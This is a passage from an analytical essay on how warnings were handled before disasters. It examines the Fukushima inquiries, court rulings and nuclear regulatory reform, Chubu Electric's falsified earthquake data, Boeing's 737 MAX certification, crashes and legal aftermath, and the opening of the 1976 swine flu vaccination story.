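NAIIC was less clear about blame. Its chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote of "willful negligence" in his introduction but also called the disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. The report attributed the root causes to organisations and regulation rather than to the competence of individuals. If Kurokawa was right, replacing the managers would have changed little. But his view that others might have acted the same way is hard to reconcile with a charge of negligence,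 and a description of national culture gives a regulator nothing specific to change.

The government's own committee also reported in July 2012, after interviewing 772 people. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) addressed the defence that the tsunami had been "beyond assumptions". The phrase can mean that nobody could have predicted an event even with the best available knowledge, or that officials knew it was possible but left it out of their plans because it seemed unlikely and money was limited. The committee concluded that the second meaning applied to the tsunami.

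It was more lenient towards the state than NAIIC. It found the government's decisions on tsunami planning off Fukushima "reasonable to a certain extent", since officials had put resources into areas with better records of past disasters. It criticised TEPCO for lacking urgency and imagination. It said the company should have prepared for a large tsunami because so few past tsunamis are well documented, and because one wave can disable many safety systems at once. It wanted precautions against a disaster on this scale "regardless of its probability of occurrence".

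No operator could apply that rule to every conceivable danger, but it makes more sense for a nuclear plant on a coast with a history of tsunamis. The committee also saw that a company might hesitate to improve a plant's safety because people could take this as an admission that the plant had been unsafe before. NAIIC's remark about lawsuits similarly suggests that a written warning can make an organisation more defensive as well as better informed.

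Neither inquiry had to decide whether a named person had broken the law. The courts did.

### Seven years of rulings

Tokyo prosecutors declined to charge anyone. A citizens' panel that reviews such decisions voted twice to prosecute, and in February 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged Muto, Takekuro and TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, with professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The charges cited 44 patients who died after evacuation from a hospital near the plant. This history comes from *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power.

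In March 2012, shareholders sued TEPCO's former directors, asking them to repay the company for its losses. Thousands of evacuees sued both TEPCO and the state. In all these cases the judges considered the same 2002 evaluation, and in most they also considered the 2008 calculation based on it.

| Ruling | Was the 2002 evaluation reliable? | Was the tsunami foreseeable? | Would precautions have worked? | Result |
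|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 (criminal) | Doubtful | Not clearly enough to require a shutdown | Only a shutdown would have been sure to work in time | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 (state liability) | Not decided | Not decided | A sea wall probably would not have | State not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 (shareholders) | Yes, enough to require action | Yes | Watertight buildings probably would have | Directors owe 13.321 trillion yen |
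| Tokyo High Court, January 2023 (criminal) | Not enough to show a realistic danger | No | Not proved | Acquittal upheld |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 (criminal) | Not enough to show a realistic danger | No | Not decided | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 (shareholders) | Not enough to require a shutdown | No | A shutdown would have been needed | Award overturned |

Katsumata died before the Supreme Court ruled in the criminal case, so its decision of March 2025 covered only Muto and Takekuro.

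The July 2022 award, worth nearly $100 billion at the time, was far more than the four directors, including TEPCO's former president Masataka Shimizu, could ever have paid. About 7.1 trillion yen of the award was for compensation to victims, and the rest was for decommissioning the plant, decontamination and other work.

The Tokyo district court acquitted the executives in 2019 but found them liable in a civil case in 2022. The higher standard of proof in criminal cases helps explain that difference, but not the high court's reversal of the civil judgment in 2025, because both courts applied the same civil standard to largely the same documents.

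A better explanation is that the judges were considering different precautions. The criminal court asked whether the evaluation was reliable enough to oblige TEPCO to shut down a large power station, and the high court asked much the same question in 2025. Shutting down a plant is drastic and expensive, so the judges wanted strong evidence of danger. The civil court of 2022 asked whether the directors should have ordered watertight doors and similar protection for essential equipment. These measures cost much less, so a disputed forecast was enough to justify them. How reliable a warning needs to be depends on what the recipient would have to do about it.

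The 2022 civil judgment seems more persuasive on this point, because TEPCO could have responded to the 2002 evaluation without accepting it in full. But the judges in 2019 and 2025 had a fair point about timing, since only a shutdown could have protected the plant immediately.

The evaluation's limited official use also counted in the executives' favour. NISA had not told power companies to design for it, and the government's disaster planners had left out this type of earthquake off Fukushima. It is harder to convict a company's managers for doubting an evaluation that the state's own preparedness experts did not act on. But unlike those planners and most other readers, TEPCO's managers had a calculation in which the tsunami flooded a nuclear plant.

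### Would a sea wall have worked?

In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled on the state's liability without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority, by three votes to one, reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the evaluation, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed to stop the tsunami it had calculated. That tsunami was highest at the south end of the site. The real one came from a much larger earthquake, carried far more water and poured over the eastern side as well. The majority concluded that the wall would probably not have stopped it, and that the state's inaction had therefore not caused the accident. The decision overturned three high court rulings against the state.

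TEPCO's staff estimated in 2008 that a sea wall would take about four years to build, so one approved by Muto that summer would not have been ready by March 2011. A wall could have been ready by then if TEPCO had done the calculation soon after the seismologists published their evaluation in 2002. The delay before the 2008 calculation may therefore have mattered more than the delay after it.

The dissenting justice, Mamoru Miura, thought the government should have demanded more than a wall, including watertight buildings. NAIIC described a precaution that did not depend on predicting a tsunami. After the September 11 attacks, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large areas to explosions or fire. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them.

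The majority's argument is convincing for a wall built only to the calculated height and shape, but much weaker for flood-proofing and backup equipment, which might have worked even against a wave from an unexpected direction. The ruling also shows that hindsight can be used to excuse people as well as to condemn them, since the justices relied on their knowledge of the real wave to decide that a precaution would have been useless. A court has to do this to decide what caused the damage, but whether officials behaved sensibly before the wave came is a separate question.

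CNIC notes that lower courts have repeatedly followed the Supreme Court since 2022. On 28 October 2026 the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 evacuees and residents just over 63 million yen in total, an average of about 300,000 yen each, and dismissed their claim against the state, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). TEPCO keeps losing such cases because Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault. Evacuees therefore don't need to prove that anyone should have foreseen the tsunami, so an award against the company does not contradict the acquittal of its executives.

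### A warning acted on at Tokai No. 2

The Tokai No. 2 plant stands about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi and belongs to another company, Japan Atomic Power. In 2007 the local prefecture, Ibaraki, published a new tsunami forecast based on the 1677 earthquake, one of the three on the seismologists' list. In response, the company built a higher wall round the pumps that supplied seawater to cool its emergency generators. The old wall was 4.9 metres above sea level and the new one 6.1.

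The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there in March 2011. Workers had finished the wall but had not sealed every opening in it, so water got through and disabled one of three pumps. The other two kept their generators running, and operators shut the reactor down safely. Without the extra height, the sea would probably have flooded all three pumps.

Japan Atomic Power's response at Tokai is good evidence that a company could act on a forecast before the science was settled and finish most of the work in time. It is weaker evidence that TEPCO's managers were unusually careless, because Japan Atomic Power needed to raise a short wall by little more than a metre, while TEPCO faced a forecast almost 10 metres above the height its plant was designed for. The wave was also much lower at Tokai than at Fukushima. The prefecture had published its forecast, so anyone could ask what Japan Atomic Power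 was doing about it, while TEPCO kept its own figure private until after the disaster.

### The new regulator

Japan began changing its nuclear regulator before the inquiries reported. In August 2011, four months before its committee's interim report, the cabinet decided to take nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Diet passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority in June 2012, about two weeks before NAIIC published its findings, and the authority replaced NISA that September. The accident itself had made the old arrangement indefensible, and the inquiries mainly supplied the detailed case for independence and better expertise.

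The authority's new standards came into force in July 2013. Companies now had to plan for a tsunami larger than any on record at their site and keep the water away from essential equipment. Preparations for severe accidents, which NISA had left to the companies, became compulsory. The 2012 law also let the authority require existing reactors to meet new standards, a power known as backfitting. According to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, power companies had lobbied against such requirements before the accident.

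Backfitting has forced reactors to stop and changed restart plans. In 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant in southern Japan had to stop because its owner had missed the deadline for a backup control facility. TEPCO faced the same problem at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the opposite coast from Fukushima. It loaded fuel into Unit 7 in 2024, but that reactor's backup facility was due by October 2025 and would not be ready until August 2029. In June 2025 the company decided to start Unit 6 first because that unit's deadline was four years later. Before the accident, by contrast, TEPCO had postponed its own deadline for earthquake checks by more than six years. Japan had 54 reactors before 2011 and 11 in operation in August 2026.

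### Chubu Electric's earthquake data

A scandal at another company, Chubu Electric Power, tested these reforms. Its Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, stands on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there. To pass the authority's review, it had to show how strongly the ground might shake.

An outside panel found that Chubu had chosen earthquake data selectively to keep the results within limits. The company had not used the method it described to the authority, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Leaders to Resign over N-Plant Data Fraud*. The irregularities went back to 2012, and Chubu had failed to act properly on two internal reports about them, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn*. On 14 September 2026 Chubu's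 president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, announced that they would resign at the end of the month. The company also withdrew its applications.

The panel did not link either man directly to the manipulation. But according to Business Day's *Chubu Electric president and chair resign over falsified quake‑safety data* (2026), senior managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the permit team when the review dragged on, which may have pushed its members into wrongdoing. Hayashi had already given up the chairmanship of the Federation of Electric Power Companies in January, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Pres. to Resign as Power Industry Group Head* reported. According to NAIIC, the industry had used this lobby group to weaken safety rules before 2011.

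The new rules did keep the Hamaoka reactors shut while the authority checked Chubu's case, and the authority suspended its review once it had evidence of manipulation. In 2009, by contrast, NISA had accepted an incomplete earthquake report from TEPCO and let its plant keep running. Chubu, whose figures were unreliable, lost its applications after more than a decade of work on them, and the problem was discovered before it could contribute to an accident.

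However, the authority learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower, not through its own review, about ten years after Chubu's first application. Chubu had treated the two internal reports much as TEPCO treated its tsunami calculation. Strict rules may even have made cheating more tempting, because an owner cannot run its reactor until it produces acceptable earthquake figures.

Resignations do not reliably show whether this will change. TEPCO's president and chairman also resigned in 2002, the year of the earthquake evaluation, after a whistleblower exposed falsified reactor inspection records. Their successors were running the company when it shelved the tsunami forecast. Chubu plans to reorganise and reapply, and the authority will again depend heavily on data the company supplies.

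## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: internal messages and a warning between two crashes

American aviation regulators, like Japan's nuclear regulator, rely heavily on information from the companies they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, at least four of these representatives knew of a worrying test result for the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and none is known to have told the agency. Two 737 MAXs later crashed, killing all 189 people aboard Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019.

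The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabiliser about four times as far, but Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis.

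### What Boeing's staff wrote before the first crash

Accounts of the case often run together warnings about several different problems. Only some of them concerned MCAS.

| Date | Document | Concerned MCAS? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Email on a simulator test | Yes | Staff repeated the result in internal papers |
| December 2015 | Question about reliance on one sensor | Yes | Boeing kept the design |
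| June 2016 | Question about faulty sensor readings | Yes | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down |
| June 2016 | Question about repeated activation | Yes | A colleague doubted it was a safety matter |
| August 2017 | Report of a cockpit alert that did not work | No, but it concerned the same sensors | Boeing postponed the repair to 2020 |
| June 2018 | Ed Pierson's email about the factory | No | A meeting five weeks later; production kept rising |

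The 2012 test is the strongest of these warnings. A Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond in four seconds. Boeing's staff included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee found no evidence that anyone had shared the finding with the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule had required the company to do so. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee's staff that he learned of the test only in 2020, while preparing for their interview. When he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single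 sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The result mattered because Boeing was counting on the crew as the backup if MCAS failed. One pilot's result could not show how often crews would fail, but a slow reaction from a professional test pilot was a good reason to test ordinary crews, especially once engineers had made MCAS more powerful. Boeing's staff instead copied the old result into new documents.

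The other MCAS documents record questions about the system. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether it was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative asked what would happen if the sensor readings were wrong. An engineer wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

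These engineers had identified the right mechanism more than two years before the first crash. But in the exchanges the committee quoted, nobody demanded a second sensor or objected to certification. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, had recommended against launching before managers overruled them. The wrong answer about faulty readings may have been worse than no answer, because it gave the representative a reason to stop asking.

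Separately, the alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because of a software error. Boeing knew this by August 2017 and then delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Lion Air's manual, dated a year later, still described the alert as working. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety. A working alert could have directed Lion Air's mechanics to the sensor, though they would have learned nothing from it about MCAS.

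Pierson was a senior supervisor at Boeing's MAX assembly plant in Renton, Washington. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, about schedule pressure and its effects on quality. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met in July, Pierson told him that the military would temporarily stop production if it had safety problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." After the first crash Pierson also wrote to Boeing's chief executive and its board.

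Pierson's email did not mention MCAS, and its connection to the crashes is uncertain. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on flight 610 was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before, so the Renton factory had not installed it. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the original sensor failed just after take-off. Ethiopian investigators later blamed electrical faults dating from production, which would support Pierson, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputed this and thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

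### The first crash as a warning

The evening before flight 610, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the newly fitted sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the crew to use the cutout switches. The crew landed safely. The captain recorded several cockpit warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn how to stop MCAS.

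Boeing and the FAA understood the mechanism within days of the crash. Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. The directive warned that a false reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". Few of the earlier documents were as specific, and this one went to every operator of the aircraft. It told crews to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it should not.

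Neither document named MCAS. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the agency had deleted the name from its draft because an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought the directive clearly insufficient because it gave a long list of symptoms that would not help a crew recognise an MCAS failure, described signs that differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and required no training. Her criticism seems right, since crews had to diagnose a fault in seconds without knowing about the system that caused it.

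Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them asked for information. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official said the aircraft's certification treated a trained pilot as part of the system. He expected the software changes to take "maybe six weeks-ish".

### Fifteen crashes in thirty years

The FAA finished a statistical analysis of the danger on 3 December 2018, nearly four weeks after the directive, according to FlightGlobal. The analysis estimated how many more MAX aircraft would crash if Boeing never corrected MCAS. It used these inputs:

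- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, with a lifetime of 30 years.
- One crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. As AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) put it, the other 99 would follow the directive and react within ten seconds.
- Each crash would kill everyone aboard, and five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

The result was slightly more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years.

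The estimate depended heavily on the second input, the share of crews who would fail to handle a false activation. A calculation like this multiplies that share by the number of false activations, so if ten crews in 100 failed, it would predict about 150 crashes. The available evidence did not justify much confidence in the figure of one in 100. Of the two known false activations in service, one killed everyone aboard and the other required a third pilot to step in. Those crews had not seen the directive, so their record probably overstated the remaining danger. But the FAA was assuming that the directive had made an enormous difference, and it did not know about Boeing's 2012 test.

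The FAA expected a fix for MCAS by July 2019, but the lifetime figure makes the decision to keep flying look reckless because it covers 30 years without one. A rough calculation gives an idea of the risk until July. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, they would fly 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019, and that many would fly about 260 aircraft-years in eight months, which implies a chance of a second crash of just under 3%. If the fleet would fly only half as much over its lifetime, because airlines would receive the aircraft gradually, the chance rises to about 5%.

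Officials could have found a risk of this size tolerable for a few months, but the first crash should have made them doubt the FAA's estimate of it. By October 2018 the MAX had been in service for 17 months, and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft. Assuming steady deliveries, the fleet had accumulated only about 170 aircraft-years before the crash. One crash is a weak basis for a rate, but the FAA's estimate implied either that the first crash had been extraordinarily bad luck or that the directive had made the aircraft more than 50 times safer.

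Several arguments supported letting the MAX keep flying. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that the design philosophy had always relied on pilots to intervene, and that work on the software had begun right after the crash. Dickson argued at a hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident, but he later acknowledged in written answers that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA had also issued its directive before the analysis was ready. It had already decided to warn pilots at once and change the software later, and the analysis did not lead it to reconsider.

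It is also unclear whether anyone with the power to ground the fleet read the analysis. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office discussed it on 11 December. Bahrami said a year later that he was not familiar with its details, and the agency would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. In February 2019 Bahrami and other officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

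The public learned of the analysis at a House hearing on 11 December 2019, according to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019). Dickson, who had taken over the FAA that August, conceded that the analysis showed an "unacceptable level of risk", according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). But he pointed to the directive as evidence that the agency had acted. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft.

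Short of grounding the aircraft, the FAA could have named MCAS in the directive or required crews to practise for a false activation in a simulator. Either would have cost much less than grounding and, like watertight doors at Fukushima, could have been justified on uncertain evidence. In January 2019 Boeing proposed the lightest level of MCAS training, in which pilots only read printed material. The FAA was still evaluating that proposal when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

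The crew of the Ethiopian aircraft had the directive's advice and used the cutout switches, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the electric power, and MCAS activated again. By 12 March, China, Britain, Australia and others had grounded the MAX, while the FAA said it had seen no data that justified doing so. On 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami how closely the two flight paths matched, and told him about a part from the wreckage that indicated the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. It had asked for proof that the MAX was unsafe, although three months earlier its own staff had predicted more crashes.

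### What investigators made of the messages

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, held five hearings and conducted about two dozen interviews. Its Democratic staff wrote the final report, which drew heavily on Boeing's emails and chats as evidence of what people had known and why they kept quiet.

Boeing's clearest motive for avoiding simulator training on the MAX was money. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Counting the aircraft Southwest had options to buy, the discount could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative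 agreed. In March 2017 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote of a simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". That December he boasted of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

These messages show that commercial pressure shaped what Boeing told its regulator, but not that the people who wrote them thought MCAS would kill anyone. The committee's staff sometimes blurred this difference by citing a document and then giving the date of the next crash. For example, they noted that the FAA told Boeing in a letter on 1 March 2019 that an evaluation was "proceeding at risk", and that the second aircraft crashed nine days later. The letter concerned Boeing's proposed level of training, and the phrase probably meant that the FAA might reject the proposal.

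Other inquiries were milder about certification. A special committee appointed by Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that its system of delegating work to manufacturers was effective. The committee did not think the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had certified it as an entirely new aircraft. The FAA's draft review of MCAS, written in February 2019, had also found that Boeing broke no rules. A more critical panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA had not been "completely unaware of MCAS", but that Boeing had given fragments of information to separate groups, none of which could easily see what the system might do.

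These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Chao's committee was reviewing a process, while the House committee was investigating what Boeing's employees knew. No rule required Boeing to report the 2012 test, so reviewers checking whether people had followed the rules could easily miss its importance. The House committee instead argued that this compliance showed the requirements were inadequate, since an aircraft could meet all of them and still crash twice in five months. That argument is convincing for a system like MCAS, but it does not show that all delegation to manufacturers is unsafe, and Congress did not abolish delegation.

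### One defendant and one company

Forkner was the only person to face criminal charges over the crashes. In March 2016, within hours after the managers approved the MCAS redesign, he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November, he told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its training report as well.

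Prosecutors argued that he had found out about the more powerful version and hidden it to save Boeing money. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had failed to tell him about it and that he was a scapegoat. The chat could support either side, because "unknowingly" suggests his earlier statements had been honest mistakes. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

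By then Boeing had accepted responsibility for much the same conduct. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and immediately agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, which was mostly compensation to airlines but included $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

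The fraud charge covered only a small part of what had happened, because prosecutors had to show that someone intended to deceive the FAA. The engineers' questions about the sensor came much closer to predicting the crashes than the messages about handling the regulator did, but only the messages helped prosecutors show intent. The agreement also left the blame with two mid-level employees, although the House committee had traced the pressure on training to a contract and a design objective set much higher up in the company.

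The families of the dead challenged the deal. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor found that prosecutors had violated the families' rights by failing to consult them, according to the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). An appeals court ruled in 2023 that it was too early to grant a remedy.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. The company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and negotiated a settlement without prosecution. According to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing would pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million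 to the families, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Spending on those programmes made up about 40% of the total.

Prosecutors told the court that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor wrote that the deal failed to "secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026) reported that the judges were unanimous and that Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families had supported the deal. Cassell complained that the court had first told the families they were too early and then that they were too late. In May the court declined to rehear the case, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

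The civil cases dealt more directly with the warning between the crashes. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. She held that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety and had ignored the red flag of the Lion Air crash. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, fined Boeing $200 million. It found that after the first crash the company had publicly vouched for the MAX's safety, although an internal review had identified MCAS as a safety issue. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time, paid $1 million. Neither he nor Boeing admitted wrongdoing.

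Boeing has also accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in the families' lawsuits, so juries decide only the damages. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* described the third trial as the one with the most evidence so far.

### The 2020 act and the warnings it answers

Engineers fixed the aircraft before Congress changed the law. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both angle-of-attack sensors, activated only once each time they showed a high angle, and could no longer overpower the pilots. Crews also had to train in a simulator. These changes addressed the questions Boeing's engineers had raised in 2015 and 2016 and the problem found in the 2012 test.

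The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Both parties supported it, although only Democratic staff had written the House report. Several of the Act's clauses correspond closely to the internal documents.

The most important provision requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about large aircraft. This includes the failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and any failure the company has concluded could be catastrophic. Boeing could no longer say it had no duty to report a result like the one from 2012. Flight manuals must also describe such systems, a requirement that responds to the decision to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

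The act also addresses the silence of the authorised representatives. The FAA must now approve each one, they may contact the agency directly, and supervisors may not interfere with their work. These clauses would have helped a representative who wanted to report a concern but feared his managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure". The clauses would have done less for the representative who asked about faulty readings in June 2016, because a colleague reassured him and he may have believed the answer.

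The act extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees who raise safety concerns, as Pierson did, and required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems with confidential channels for reporting hazards. Employees can now complain with less risk to their jobs, but the act does not require managers to slow production in response.

Congress also ordered a review of how the FAA analyzes risk. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported in 2022 and recommended treating human error more systematically, which was the weakest part of the 2018 estimate. But the act set no level of predicted risk at which the FAA must ground an aircraft, so officials could still let one fly while awaiting a repair, even with an estimate of 15 crashes.

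Congress weakened one clause of the act within two years. The clause barred the FAA from certifying new aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a system that displays faults in order of importance. Every other Boeing airliner family had such a system, and the House committee thought it might have reduced the confusion on both flights. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by the deadline, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

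### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died, and the crew landed safely. The blowout happened two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire.

The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at the Renton factory had opened it the previous September so a supplier's staff could repair rivets. Nobody recorded the removal, so nobody inspected the plug after workers closed it. In its final report, in June 2025, the board blamed Boeing for failing to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated problems, already on record, with the same procedure for removing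 parts.

The blowout is weak evidence about whether the MCAS reforms worked, because the new disclosure rules apply to an aircraft's design and this was a manufacturing error. It is a better test of how Boeing had responded to Pierson. His complaints about pressure and poor quality control in the same factory fitted this accident quite well, though they had fitted the 2018 and 2019 crashes poorly. He wrote more than five years before the blowout and did not predict a missing bolt or an unrecorded repair, but a manager who had acted on his 2018 email would have been looking for faults of this general kind.

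Other evidence suggested that employees still had trouble getting their warnings heard. An expert panel that the act had created to examine Boeing's safety culture did most of its work before the blowout and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees, and that some staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected with the blowout, and for interfering with the independence of safety officials, Reuters reported. The proposed fine was roughly what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed one of the company's representatives to approve a MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The case is mixed evidence about the reform, because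 the pressure continued after Congress prohibited it, but the representative refused to sign and the FAA learned of the case.

Shareholders have had less success over the blowout than over the crashes. A Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold directors and officers responsible for the manufacturing problems, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. On 20 July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the blowout could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

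## Swine flu, 1976: a warning that was acted on and did not come true

In March 1976 the American government acted on a warning about influenza much faster than the FAA acted on the 737 MAX, which it kept flying for three months after its own staff had predicted more crashes. On 13 March David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), finished a memo about a possible pandemic. Eleven days later President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, a rare side effect of the vaccine ended the programme, and Sencer lost his job.

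### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976, many new recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. Most of the flu cases came from the A/Victoria strain, which was already circulating, but laboratories found a swine flu virus in five soldiers, one of whom had died. Blood tests later revealed eight more cases. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, put the number of recruits infected at about 230, although estimates at the time ran as high as 500. The patients investigators interviewed had not been near pigs, so the virus had evidently passed from person to person.

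This alarmed specialists because they believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 had antibodies to the new virus, and its surface proteins differed from those of the strains in circulation. Such a change, called an antigenic shift, had led to pandemics in 1957 and 1968. That February, Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years and another was due soon.

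The virus seemed to have stopped spreading, which was evidence against a pandemic. By early March, the Army, the state health departments and the World Health Organization had found no person-to-person spread outside Fort Dix.

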